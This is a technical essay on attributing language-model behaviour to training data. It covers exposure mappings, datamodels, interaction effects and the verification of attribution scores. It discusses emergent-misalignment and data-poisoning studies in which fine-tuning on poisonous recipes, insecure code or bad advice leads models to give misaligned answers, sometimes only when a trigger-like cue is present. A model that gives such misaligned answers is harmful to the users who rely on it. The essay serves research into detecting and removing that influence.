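If the exposure is just the unit's own treatment, the mapping is equivalent to the no-interference assumption. If every assignment counts as a separate exposure, the mapping can't be wrong, but it is useless because no assignment provides information about another. An experimenter has to use judgement to choose a mapping between these extremes.

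Aronow and Samii wrote about people in networks, so applying their framework to training data is an extrapolation. One way is to make training examples the treated units and test prompts the measured units. Prompt $i$ has the outcome $f_i(x)$, such as the rate of misaligned answers to it, and the behaviour score $f(x)$ is the average over prompts. The traits of a prompt include its topic, so the same training set can give different exposures to a question about fishing and a question about marriage. The formulas still hold, because they don't require the measured units to be the treated ones.

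### Exposure probabilities and rare exposures

The experimenter chooses how to randomise, and can therefore calculate the probability that unit $i$ receives exposure $e$:

$$\pi_i(e) = \sum_{x\,:\,g(x, t_i) = e} \Pr(x).$$

If there are too many assignments to list, a computer can draw some at random and count how often each exposure comes up, which requires no training. The probabilities usually differ between units. A prompt on a common topic has many related documents, so at least one of them is likely to be in the training set. Aronow and Samii correct for this with an inverse-probability estimator, which divides each observed outcome by the probability of the exposure that produced it. For $m$ prompts with exposures $E_i$, the estimated average outcome under exposure $e$ is

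$$\hat\mu(e) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,:\,E_i = e} \frac{f_i}{\pi_i(e)}.$$

Suppose prompt A has one related document and prompt B has three others. Each document enters the training set independently with probability 0.5, and a prompt is exposed if at least one of its documents is in the set. A is therefore exposed with probability 1/2 and B with probability 7/8. When exposed, A produces misaligned answers 10% of the time and B 40% of the time, so the true average under exposure across the two prompts is 25%.

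| Exposed prompts | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7/16 | 25% | 32.9% |
| B only | 7/16 | 40% | 22.9% |
| A only | 1/16 | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 1/16 | none | 0% |

Over repeated experiments, the weighted estimate averages exactly 25%. The plain average is higher, with a mean of 31% over the experiments where it is defined, because B has the higher rate and is also exposed more often.

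If a unit has no chance of receiving an exposure, the experiment can't estimate its outcome under that exposure, and Aronow and Samii leave such units out of the average. If the chance is small, the weights make the estimate very noisy. By their variance formula, a unit with outcome $y$ and exposure probability $\pi$ contributes a term with standard deviation $y\sqrt{(1-\pi)/\pi}$. For prompt B this is 15 percentage points, but it would be 1,264 points if B's probability of exposure were one in a thousand.

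If a passage has 20 near-duplicates and each enters the training set independently with probability 0.5, all 20 are missing in about one run in a million, yet a claim about deleting the passage concerns that case. Including or excluding all 20 together raises the chance to one in two, but then no run contains only some of them. An analyst therefore has to choose the exposure mapping before designing the experiment.

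A mapping based on the whole dataset, such as the total number of harmful examples, gives every prompt the same exposure, so the analyst observes only one exposure level per training run, however many prompts they test. Aronow and Samii's large-sample guarantees require most pairs of units to have independent exposures, but no pair does under this mapping.

### Candidate mappings for training data

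The table lists five simple ways to summarise a training set that contains some harmful examples. They adapt the network idea and are not established results.

| Mapping | Training sets are equivalent if they have | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The same number of harmful examples | Harmful examples are interchangeable and benign ones have no effect |
| Fraction | The same share of harmful examples | The size of the dataset has no effect |
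| Near-duplicates | The same number of close copies of a given passage | Copies are interchangeable and less similar text has no effect |
| Source | The same number of harmful examples from each source | Examples from one source are interchangeable |
| Position | Harmful examples at the same points in training | Timing matters, but which harmful example comes when does not |

The count and the fraction lead to different predictions as a dataset grows. Experiments that plant poisoned documents in pretraining data support the count, since the number needed for an attack stays nearly constant. But Paulo and colleagues found that harmful examples cause different amounts of misalignment, and that the most damaging ones differ from model to model. A plain count can therefore be right only on average, for examples drawn at random from the same pool.

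There is direct evidence that an example's position in training matters, at least for memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted canaries, made-up strings that reveal whether a model has memorised its training data. In a toy email-rewriting task, moving the same appearances of a canary later in training increased memorisation. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a learning rate that shrank over time, memorisation instead fell as the last appearances moved from about 50% to 95% of the way through training, probably because late examples change the parameters less when the steps are small. Appearances 125 updates apart also led to stronger memorisation than appearances 16 updates apart. A mapping based on position would therefore have to include the learning rate and the gaps between appearances.

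Adding features to an exposure mapping makes it more believable but makes each exposure rarer. Suppose there are ten harmful examples, five from each of two sources, and each is included independently with probability 0.5. Exactly five are present in 25% of runs, but only 0.1% of runs contain all five from one particular source and none from the other.

### When the mapping is wrong

A developer can check a mapping by training on two different sets that have the same exposure. If the scores differ by more than the noise between runs, the mapping is wrong for that score. Network experimenters can't go back and observe the same outcomes under different treatments, so they need a less direct test. Tiwari and Basu subtract the part of each outcome that the exposure predicts and check whether the remainder is related to the treatments, which it shouldn't be if the mapping is right. They also cite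 a proof by Gao and colleagues that no randomisation test of this kind can be informative without some restriction on how outcomes may depend on treatments. Retraining avoids part of this difficulty because one pair of sets with the same exposure but different scores is enough to refute a mapping, although pairs with matching scores can't prove a mapping right, however many are tested.

#### Exposures as definitions

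Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, argues that a wrong mapping can still be useful. Exposure mappings usually have two roles, which are to define the effect of interest and to encode the assumption that nothing else matters. Sävje proposes keeping the definition and dropping the assumption. A vaccine study can measure how vaccination protects other members of a household without claiming that it has no effect on the neighbours. The outcome under exposure $e$ becomes an average over all the assignments that produce it,

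$$\bar f(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid g(X) = e\big],$$

where $X$ is the training set that the experiment happens to draw. Like other expected effects, this depends on the experimental design. In the threshold example, take a mapping that counts only examples 1 to 5 and ignores the rest. If every example has an inclusion probability of 0.5, the expected effect of having all five rather than none is 0.97, because at least one of the other five is nearly always there to complete the six. With an inclusion probability of 0.1, it is 0.41.

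Sävje proves that the standard estimators approach these expected effects in large samples even if the mapping is badly wrong, provided that the resulting errors are only weakly related across units. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, describes a similar result by Leung for mappings that cover only a unit's network neighbourhood. Weak dependence is plausible for households scattered over a country but not for prompts put to a single model, because anything the mapping leaves out can shift the answers to all of them at once. Sävje's result is more useful for separate training runs, each with its own random training set, because their errors are independent.

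#### Whether exposure effects can guide decisions

Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept Sävje's mathematics but reject the recommendation. Their example is a police department that assigns extra officers to random city blocks and wants to know how many crimes an extra officer prevents. Suppose an extra officer on one block displaces ten crimes to a block two streets away. Using a mapping that covers only adjacent blocks, the department would estimate a direct effect of −10 and no spillover, and conclude that it had prevented ten crimes when it had prevented none. In their model, a spillover effect estimated using the wrong neighbourhoods can have essentially any size and either sign.

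Auerbach and colleagues allow two exceptions. A nonzero estimate is evidence that some spillover exists, and if all spillovers have the same sign, the estimate has that sign too.

Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, offer a partial answer. They consider the effect of slightly raising every unit's probability of treatment, and show that a wrong mapping instead estimates the corresponding effect in an approximate model. Among all models that use only the chosen summary, this is the one closest to the true outcomes in mean squared error. How close the estimated effect is to the true effect depends on how much the summary leaves out. In the threshold example at an inclusion probability of 0.5, the true effect is 2.46. The mapping that counts only examples 1 to 5 gives 1.23, exactly half, because it omits the contribution of the other five. Park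 and Yang do not claim that every mapping is adequate.

For data attribution, I think the objection by Auerbach and colleagues is stronger when the claim is about deleting particular documents. An approximation that is best on average over random training sets may be poor for the one set the claim is about. Sävje's approach works better when the decision resembles the experiment, such as when a developer wants to know the effect of an imperfect filter that removes examples more or less at random.

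#### Learned mappings

An analyst could also learn the mapping from data and keep whichever one predicts best, but mappings that predict almost equally well can give different spillover estimates. Cao (2026), in *Causal Inference under Interference with Learned Exposure Mappings*, shows this with air pollution, where the health effects of cutting emissions in one place depend on how the air carries pollutants elsewhere. Cao fitted four models of this transport to the same simulated data. All four explained 97.0% to 97.5% of the variation in pollution, but their spillover estimates ranged from 1.78 to 2.27, when the true value was 2.0. For a cut at a single source, the estimates ranged from 0.51 to 1.56. The estimated overall effect of an intervention, however, varied only from 0.303 to 0.305.

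The simulation was simple, but the same thing could easily happen with training data. Two learned mappings might predict the scores of random training sets equally well and still give different predictions for deleting one small cluster of documents, because few random training sets lack the whole cluster. Accuracy on random training sets is a good reason to trust a mapping for broad changes to a dataset, but it's safer to test a targeted deletion directly.

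### Testing the mappings on misalignment data

#### Harmful recipes and a matching cue

The fish-recipe experiment in *Conditional misalignment* used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with the share of poisonous fish recipes set at 10%, 20% or 30%. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, each in a standard version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 0% for the standard versions of both questions.

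Misalignment on the fish versions increased with the share of poisonous recipes. The main text reports no misalignment on standard questions in any mixture, but the appendix shows some at higher shares, and GPT-4.1 already showed it on several standard questions at 10%.

These results rule out a single curve relating the fraction of harmful data to misalignment on every prompt. They don't rule out the fraction as a summary of the training set, because a properly specified mapping allows prompts to respond differently to the same fraction. A direct test would poison the same fraction of meat recipes instead and ask the fishing questions again. If the misalignment rate fell, two training sets with the same count and fraction of harmful examples would have given different scores.

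#### Containment without benign data

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) comes close to this test. Saxena fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,247 pieces of bad medical advice and no benign data. Every user message in training ended with a request to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of test questions that included this request, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% of those that didn't.

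The baseline models, apparently trained on the same kind of advice without the tag request, gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. All of the training data was harmful, both with and without the tag request. If the baseline did use the same number of examples, neither the number nor the fraction of harmful examples summarises the training set sufficiently. The mapping also needs to record how well the test prompt matches the context of the harmful examples. This match seems to be a matter of degree, since in one test the rate of misaligned answers was 21.8% with the original request and 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings.

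Saxena goes too far in concluding that mixing in benign data plays no role in confining misalignment to the cue. Adding all the available benign medical examples to the training data of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, changed the misalignment rate from 22.8% to 18.5% with the cue and from 0.0% to 0.5% without it. But there were only 423 of these examples, so the harmful share never fell below about 75%. With risky financial advice and no benign data, the rates without the cue were 6.25% to 16.25%, and a modest amount of benign data reduced them to between 0% and 6.25%. The medical results show that benign data isn't always needed to confine misalignment to the cue, but the financial results suggest that it can help.

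#### Benign data and training order

Another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, which mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, gives stronger evidence that benign data has an effect. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the standard questions. With 10% chat in the mixture, the rate was below 0.4%. The slightly lower count of harmful examples is unlikely to explain the drop, since Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of their bad advice with almost no effect. The result counts against any mapping that ignores benign data.

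A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string brought the misalignment back. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when 90% of the data was insecure code, and 22.3% of the time when only 20% was. The benign data nearly eliminated misalignment on standard questions but had little effect when the prompt resembled the harmful examples. Saxena's cue may have worked without benign data because every training message contained the same request, which is easier to associate with the harmful answers than a general coding context.

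The fraction of insecure code also fails to predict misalignment in another comparison. *Persona Features* found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, whereas models trained on mixtures with chat gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even at 90% insecure code. The two studies used different benign data and different test questions, so the comparison only hints that the type of benign data matters as well as the amount.

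On some questions, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined as the share grew. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. The effects of adding harmful data and removing benign data therefore don't all have the same sign, so one of the exceptions that Auerbach and colleagues allow doesn't apply.

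Training order makes an even larger difference. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and on 10,000 chat examples afterwards, only 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned. The insecure code dataset has 6,000 examples, so the harmful share was about 38%. At that share, shuffled data should give a rate between 22.3% and 25.0%. The runs may have differed in size and settings, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. The gap rules out the count, the fraction and any other mapping that ignores order.

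#### A benign mixture as a control

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that the right mapping also depends on the behaviour score. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad data from four domains and measured how much this raised the probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The average log-probability of these answers rose by 128.2 nats (natural-log units). Fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless data with the same number of tokens and spread over domains raised it by 115.2 nats.

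About 90% of the measured shift therefore came from fine-tuning on varied data of any kind. The original model and the model fine-tuned on the benign mixture both have a harmful count of zero, yet their scores differ by 115.2 nats, so the count of harmful examples is the wrong mapping for this score. Without the benign control, a researcher could have attributed the whole shift to the harmful examples.

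For the answers that the models actually wrote, however, whether the training data was harmful made most of the difference. A judge model rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on the bad mixture and 1.0% after training on the benign one, so a mapping that records only the amount and variety of the data is wrong for this score. The two scores can differ because a misaligned answer can become far more probable and still be very unlikely. Fine-tuning also made the aligned answers more probable, by 62.1 to 84.3 nats across the mixtures.

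Nadaf's results are less clear on whether the number of domains the bad data comes from matters. The judged rate was 26.9% for four domains and averaged 15.4% for single domains, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable, and one pair of domains reached 41.0%. The combination of domains may matter more than their number.

#### The cost of an adequate mapping

For the rate of misaligned answers, a plausible mapping would need to include at least the amount of harmful data that matches the prompt's context, the amount of other harmful data, the amount of benign data, and the order of training. Five levels of each give 625 combinations, so training twelve models per combination would take 7,500 runs. A developer could reduce the number of runs by assuming that the features have separate, additive effects, but the results with mixed data give good reason to test that assumption first.

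## Testing whether the effects of examples add up

Assuming that the effects of examples add up makes attribution practical, because it replaces $2^n$ unknown scores, one for each subset of the $n$ training examples, with one number per example and a constant. To test this assumption, an analyst can train models on many random subsets of the data, fit the additive model that best predicts their scores, and measure how much of the variation in scores it leaves unexplained.

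### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts the behaviour score from the list of included examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method and used a linear function,

$$g(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i x_i.$$

To build one, they draw a random subset of the training data, train a model on it from scratch and record the score. After many repetitions, they regress the scores on the inclusion indicators $x_i$. For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 images. They reuse these classifiers for every test image and repeat only the regression.

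With 50,000 coefficients, an ordinary regression fits a lot of noise. Ilyas and colleagues used the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. A regression without the penalty, fitted to results from 300,000 models, predicted less accurately than one with a well-chosen penalty fitted to results from 10,000.

The score for each test image was the margin, which is the classifier's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class. On new random halves of the data, predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. That correlation was calculated across many test images, and some are easy whatever the training set, so part of it may come from differences in difficulty between images. However, predicted and actual margins were also correlated when each image was considered separately.

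A random half of the training set rarely leaves out a whole cluster of similar images, so Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, such as the ones most similar to the test image. Predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96, again pooled over test images. The datamodels also predicted that, for a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen for that test image would make classifiers get it wrong. Retraining confirmed the estimated group sizes for over 90% of the 300 test images they checked. Adding up effects therefore predicts margins on CIFAR-10 well even for some targeted deletions.

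### Single effects and interactions

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out what a linear datamodel captures and what it leaves out. They assume that each example is included independently with probability $p$. The first step is to rescale each inclusion indicator so that it has mean 0 and variance 1:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

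Any behaviour score, however complicated, is then a sum of a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole set:

$$f(x) = \hat f_\emptyset + \sum_i \hat f_{i}\, z_i + \sum_{i<j} \hat f_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \dots$$

This is a Fourier decomposition, with products of the $z_i$ in place of sine waves. The constant $\hat f_\emptyset$ is the average score. Because the $z_i$ are independent and average zero, any two different products are uncorrelated, and the variance of $f$ is the sum of all the squared coefficients except the constant's. Let $B_1$ be the sum of the squared coefficients for single examples, $B_2$ the sum for pairs, and $B_{\ge 2}$ the sum for all groups of two or more.

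A linear datamodel can use only the constant and the single-example terms. Since the other terms are uncorrelated with these, the best it can do is match them exactly. Its coefficients are therefore

$$\theta_i = \frac{\hat f_i}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \tau_i(p),$$

which are the expected effects defined earlier, and its mean squared error is exactly $B_{\ge 2}$. The lasso changes the coefficients by moving each $\hat f_i$ towards zero by a fixed amount and setting the small ones to zero. A zero in a lasso datamodel is therefore weak evidence that an example has no effect, particularly if it belongs to a large group of examples with small effects.

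Two examples are enough to show what the interaction terms add. At $p = 0.5$, a redundant pair and a complementary pair have the same expected effects, and a linear datamodel explains two thirds of the variance in both cases. The two patterns differ only in the constant and in the sign of the pair's coefficient, which is −0.25 for the redundant pair and +0.25 for the complementary pair.

In the ten-example threshold case at $p = 0.5$, the datamodel gives each example a coefficient of 0.246. It predicts a score of 0.38 when five examples are present and 0.62 when six are, but the true scores are 0 and 1. It predicts −0.85 for the empty set. It still explains about 64% of the variance because training sets near the extremes are rare. At $p = 0.9$, it explains only 3%. Whether effects add up therefore depends on the inclusion probability as well as on the model and data.

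### Estimating the interactions without fitting a datamodel

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate $B_{\ge 2}$ without computing any coefficients, so researchers can check how well a datamodel would fit before fitting one. The method uses noise stability, which measures how similar the scores are for two overlapping training sets.

Start with a random training set $x$. To make a second set $x'$, go through the examples one at a time. With probability $\rho$, leave the example as it is in $x$. Otherwise draw again, including it with probability $p$. Both sets then have the same distribution, and $\rho$ controls how much they have in common beyond chance. The noise stability is the average product of their scores,

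$$h(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + B_3\rho^3 + \dots,$$

where $B_0$ is the square of the average score. The powers of $\rho$ appear because the correlation between $z_i$ and $z_i'$ is $\rho$, so for a product of $k$ independent examples it is $\rho^k$. A large interaction contributes to $h$ only if the two sets agree on all of its members, and its contribution fades quickly as $\rho$ falls.

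The algorithm follows from this polynomial:

1. Choose a few small values of $\rho$, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, as well as $\rho = 1$.
2. For each value, draw many pairs of training sets, train a model on each set, multiply the two scores and average the products. At $\rho = 0$ the sets are unrelated, and at $\rho = 1$ they are identical.
3. Fit a quadratic with no negative coefficients to the averages. Its constant and slope at zero estimate $B_0$ and $B_1$.
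4. Subtract both from $h(1)$, which is the sum of all the terms. What remains is the estimate of $B_{\ge 2}$.

The number of training runs the algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of examples, $n$. The algorithm estimates a few averages of a bounded quantity, and the error of an average depends on the number of draws and the spread of the values. A regression has to estimate a separate coefficient for each example, so in general it needs a number of runs proportional to $n$, although the lasso needs fewer if only a few examples matter. Each run still takes longer on a larger dataset.

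To estimate $B_{\ge 2}$ to within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ runs, where an ordinary average would need $1/\epsilon^2$. It needs more runs because it estimates a slope. If $\rho$ is large, the higher-order terms of the polynomial distort the estimate. If $\rho$ is small, the change in $h$ is also small and can be hard to distinguish from noise. In the threshold example at $p = 0.5$, $h$ rises only from 0.142 to 0.157 between $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$. With 600 pairs of training sets, each of those averages has a standard error of about 0.014, nearly as large as the difference between them.

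### Results for 1,000 test images

Saunshi and colleagues tried the algorithm on CIFAR-10 in 2022. They trained small classifiers on random sets of about 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000. They drew 600 pairs of sets for each of three values of $\rho$ and trained ten models on every set, or 36,000 runs of about 30 seconds each. The behaviour scores were the margins on 1,000 test images.

They report that the normalised residual, $B_{\ge 2}/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, was below 0.1 for almost half of the test images. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero, and best where the classifiers were confidently right or confidently wrong. The estimates were somewhat noisy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between two sets made using different values of $\rho$.

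These results are weaker evidence for additivity than they appear. The denominator $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ includes the square of the average score, so the normalised residual can be small just because the average is large. In the threshold example at $p = 0.9$, the normalised residual is 0.0016, even though the linear model explains only 3% of the variance.

The same thing probably happened with many of the test images. About 44% of them had a normalised noise stability, $h(\rho)/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, above 0.9. The small values of $\rho$ in the experiment were 0.2 or less, and there the ratio can exceed 0.9 only if the squared average makes up at least 87% of $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. For those images, a constant that ignored the training data would have a normalised residual of 0.125 or lower. The poor fit near the decision boundary may have the same explanation, since an average margin near zero makes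 the denominator small.

A better measure is the share of the variance that comes from interactions, $B_{\ge 2}/(h(1) - B_0)$. It requires no additional training runs. In the threshold example, this share is 36% at $p = 0.5$ and 97% at $p = 0.9$.

### Language models

More recent tests on language models mostly measure how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining, usually with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs. A high LDS means that the effects come close to adding up on those subsets, at least well enough to rank the subsets by output. A low LDS is harder to interpret, because it could result from interactions, inaccurate scores or noise between runs.

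The best result comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which computed the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on instruction data and then deleted random 1% subsets of that data. Predicted and actual test losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single such derivative can predict the result for any subset, because the prediction is a sum over examples.

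Ilyas and Engstrom predict individual runs with a fixed random seed. To avoid the shift in later examples that Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn about, they set a deleted example's weight to zero and leave everything else in place. They also adjust the training procedure so that small changes in these weights have smooth effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and they argue that no additive method can predict well for those.

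Even a correlation of 0.97 doesn't show that effects add up for a targeted deletion. Almost any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, and a training set missing a random 1% is close to the full set. If a dataset contained the ten threshold examples, the derivative at the full set would be zero for all ten, so a linear estimate would wrongly predict that removing them all has no effect. The test would almost never reveal this mistake, because a random 1% deletion would remove five or more of the ten only about once in 40 million attempts.

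Results for pretraining are much worse. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Their method learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate the effect of training on a subset, then solves for individual scores by assuming that effects add up. It reached an LDS of only 0.16 to 0.18, still the highest of any method they tested.

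Dagli and colleagues write that the assumption that examples' effects add up holds robustly for standard pretraining and instruction tuning. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) below 0.2 is weak evidence for that. The imitated effects can't show whether the assumption holds either, because the training objective includes a penalty that pushes them towards additivity.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, do not assume that the effects of examples add up. Their method, AirRep, converts each training example to a vector and takes a weighted average of the vectors in a group. Each weight depends on the other examples in the group, so the group's score is not the sum of its examples' separate scores. On fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B models, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26 over four datasets, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based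 method. But AirRep also trains its vectors on the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so the gain may have little to do with interactions. Dagli and colleagues' additive method did better than AirRep on two of the same datasets and worse on the other two.

Other work gives more direct reasons to expect interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits datamodels built from decision trees, which can represent interactions. For a selection of CIFAR-10 test images, it identified very similar training images as redundant and some images from different classes as complementary, in line with what Heo and colleagues derived. *Under the Influence* (2026) retrained GPT-2-style models to study behaviours chosen because they plausibly depend on specific examples, and concluded that interactions matter considerably even for these behaviours. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which trained 270 small language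 models with different groups of sentences removed, warns that influence functions may miss redundancy when the effect is measurable only if the entire group is removed.

### The effect of deleting a group

The decomposition also shows how far a sum of individual effects can be from the effect of a group. Take a random training set $x$ and delete every member of a group $G$ that happens to be in it, leaving $x \setminus G$. Deletion sets $x_i$ to 0, so for each member of the group

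$$z_i = -\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Averaging over the other examples removes every term that involves any of them. Only the terms made up entirely of members of $G$ are left, and subtracting them from the original average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus G)\big] = p\sum_{i \in G}\tau_i(p) \;-\; \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq G \\ |T| \ge 2}} \left(-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right)^{|T|} \hat f_T .$$

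The first part is the linear prediction, which contains the factor $p$ because an example that is already missing can't be deleted. The second part is the correction for interactions. At $p = 0.5$, the linear prediction is 0.5 for both a redundant pair and a complementary pair. The correction raises it to 0.75 for the redundant pair and lowers it to 0.25 for the complementary pair.

The table applies the formula to the threshold example.

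| Examples deleted | True effect, $p = 0.5$ | Linear prediction | True effect, $p = 0.9$ | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 0.246 | 0.036 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.369 | 0.148 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.377 | 0.615 | 0.998 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.377 | 1.23 | 0.998 | 0.067 |

At $p = 0.5$, the typical training set has five of the ten examples and is close to the threshold. Single deletions often matter, but after a few of them the behaviour is nearly always gone and further deletions can't reduce it, so the linear prediction for deleting all ten is more than three times too large. At $p = 0.9$, the typical set has nine examples and can lose three without any change in behaviour. Single deletions therefore hardly ever matter, and the linear prediction for deleting all ten is about 15 times too small.

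Saunshi and colleagues prove a lemma about the second situation. Suppose a behaviour appears when more than half of a set of related examples are present, and $p$ is above 0.5. They state that deleting $k$ of the examples has at least

$$\frac{(2(1-p))^{-(k-1)}}{k}$$

times the summed effect of deleting each one separately. This factor grows exponentially with $k$. Every deletion brings the typical training set closer to the threshold, and the chance of ending up below it multiplies each time.

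The proof relies on approximations for deleting a small fraction of the examples, so the printed bound shouldn't be applied to larger deletions. In the threshold example at $p = 0.9$, it gives a factor of at least 2.5 for two deletions, and the true ratio is 2.7. For three deletions it gives at least 8.3, but the true ratio is 7.4. For all ten it would imply an effect of over 13,000 on a score that can't exceed 1. The lemma is still useful for describing how quickly the gap can grow.

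A datamodel that fits well on average can therefore fail badly on the specific deletion we want to predict. Saunshi and colleagues bound the correction term by $(1-p)^{-k/2}\sqrt{B_{\ge 2}}$, where $k$ is the size of the group. At $p = 0.5$, with a residual $B_{\ge 2}$ of only 0.0001 and a group of 20, the bound is about 10, which is too large to be informative for a score between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues measured much more favourable behaviour, in which effects grew roughly in proportion to the number of deleted images or more slowly. One likely reason is that they measured margins rather than probabilities.

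### Log-odds and probabilities

Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability $q$, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, has no such limits. Suppose a model's log-odds of giving a misaligned answer start at −6 and rise by 1 for each of ten harmful examples. The effects add up perfectly on this scale, but the misalignment rate looks as if it has a threshold:

| Harmful examples included | Log-odds | Misalignment rate |
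|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 4 | 98% |

Each example adds 1 to the log-odds whatever else is in the training set, but removing one lowers the rate by 3 points if all ten are present and by 23 points if only six are. An analyst who looked only at rates would therefore conclude that the examples interfere strongly. Saunshi and colleagues make this point with a formula of the same form and suggest that it helps explain why datamodels predict margins so well. Their formula is additive in log-odds by construction, so it shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't establish that real models behave this way.

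Log-odds also make it possible to estimate the size of the floor effect in the results of Tice and colleagues, where filtering lowered a misalignment rate of 45% by 14 points but a rate of 9% by little or nothing. If filtering had a constant effect in log-odds, it would lower the 9% rate to about 5%, a drop of 4 points. Most of the apparent interaction, 10 of the 14 points, may therefore come from measuring the effect as a change in rates instead of log-odds.

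Using log-odds can't remove every kind of interference. If adding example B has no effect when A is present but has one when A is absent, that remains true on any scale. This approach works only if something in the model keeps changing while the rate stays the same. There is some evidence of this for emergent misalignment, since *Persona Features* found an internal feature growing more active while the misalignment score was still zero.

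If none of 1,000 sampled answers is misaligned, the estimated log-odds of misalignment are minus infinity. A developer can avoid this by computing the probability that the model assigns to particular misaligned answers, but Nadaf's results show that training data can affect this probability quite differently from how it affects the answers the model writes. The log-odds of the average rate across prompts also differ from the average of each prompt's log-odds, so effects that add up for each prompt may not add up for the overall rate. A developer who cares about the rate has to add up the effects in log-odds and then convert the final prediction back to a rate.

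### Verifying someone else's scores

Few organisations can afford the thousands of training runs that a datamodel takes. So a regulator, or someone paid for their data according to its attribution score, may have to rely on the developer's scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) shows how a third party could check such scores with far fewer runs.

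To judge the developer's scores, the third party needs to know both their prediction error and the smallest error that any additive scores could have, which is exactly $B_{\ge 2}$. Suppose the third party trains some models on random subsets and finds that the scores have a mean squared error of 0.22. Without $B_{\ge 2}$, it can't tell whether that is the smallest possible error or whether honestly computed scores could have had an error of 0.022. A developer who wanted to pay contributors less could therefore halve every score and blame the larger error on interactions.

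In the simplest protocol, the third party estimates both errors and accepts the scores if they are close. Residual estimation dominates the cost, at around $1/\epsilon^3$ training runs. Karchmer and colleagues reduce the third party's share to around $1/\epsilon^2$ by making the developer do most of the training:

1. The third party sends the developer a list of random training subsets, with a random seed for each.
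2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with the attribution scores.
3. The third party secretly picks some of the subsets, repeats the training, and rejects everything if any model doesn't match.
4. It uses the developer's models to estimate $B_{\ge 2}$, and trains some models of its own to estimate the error of the scores.
5. It accepts the scores if their error is close enough to $B_{\ge 2}$.

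A developer who fakes many of the models will probably fail the spot checks. A few fakes may go unnoticed, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that they can't shift the estimate of $B_{\ge 2}$ by much. As with residual estimation, the number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. The third party needs the training data and code, and must reproduce a training run closely enough to recognise a fake, which is difficult when parallel computation makes runs slightly random.

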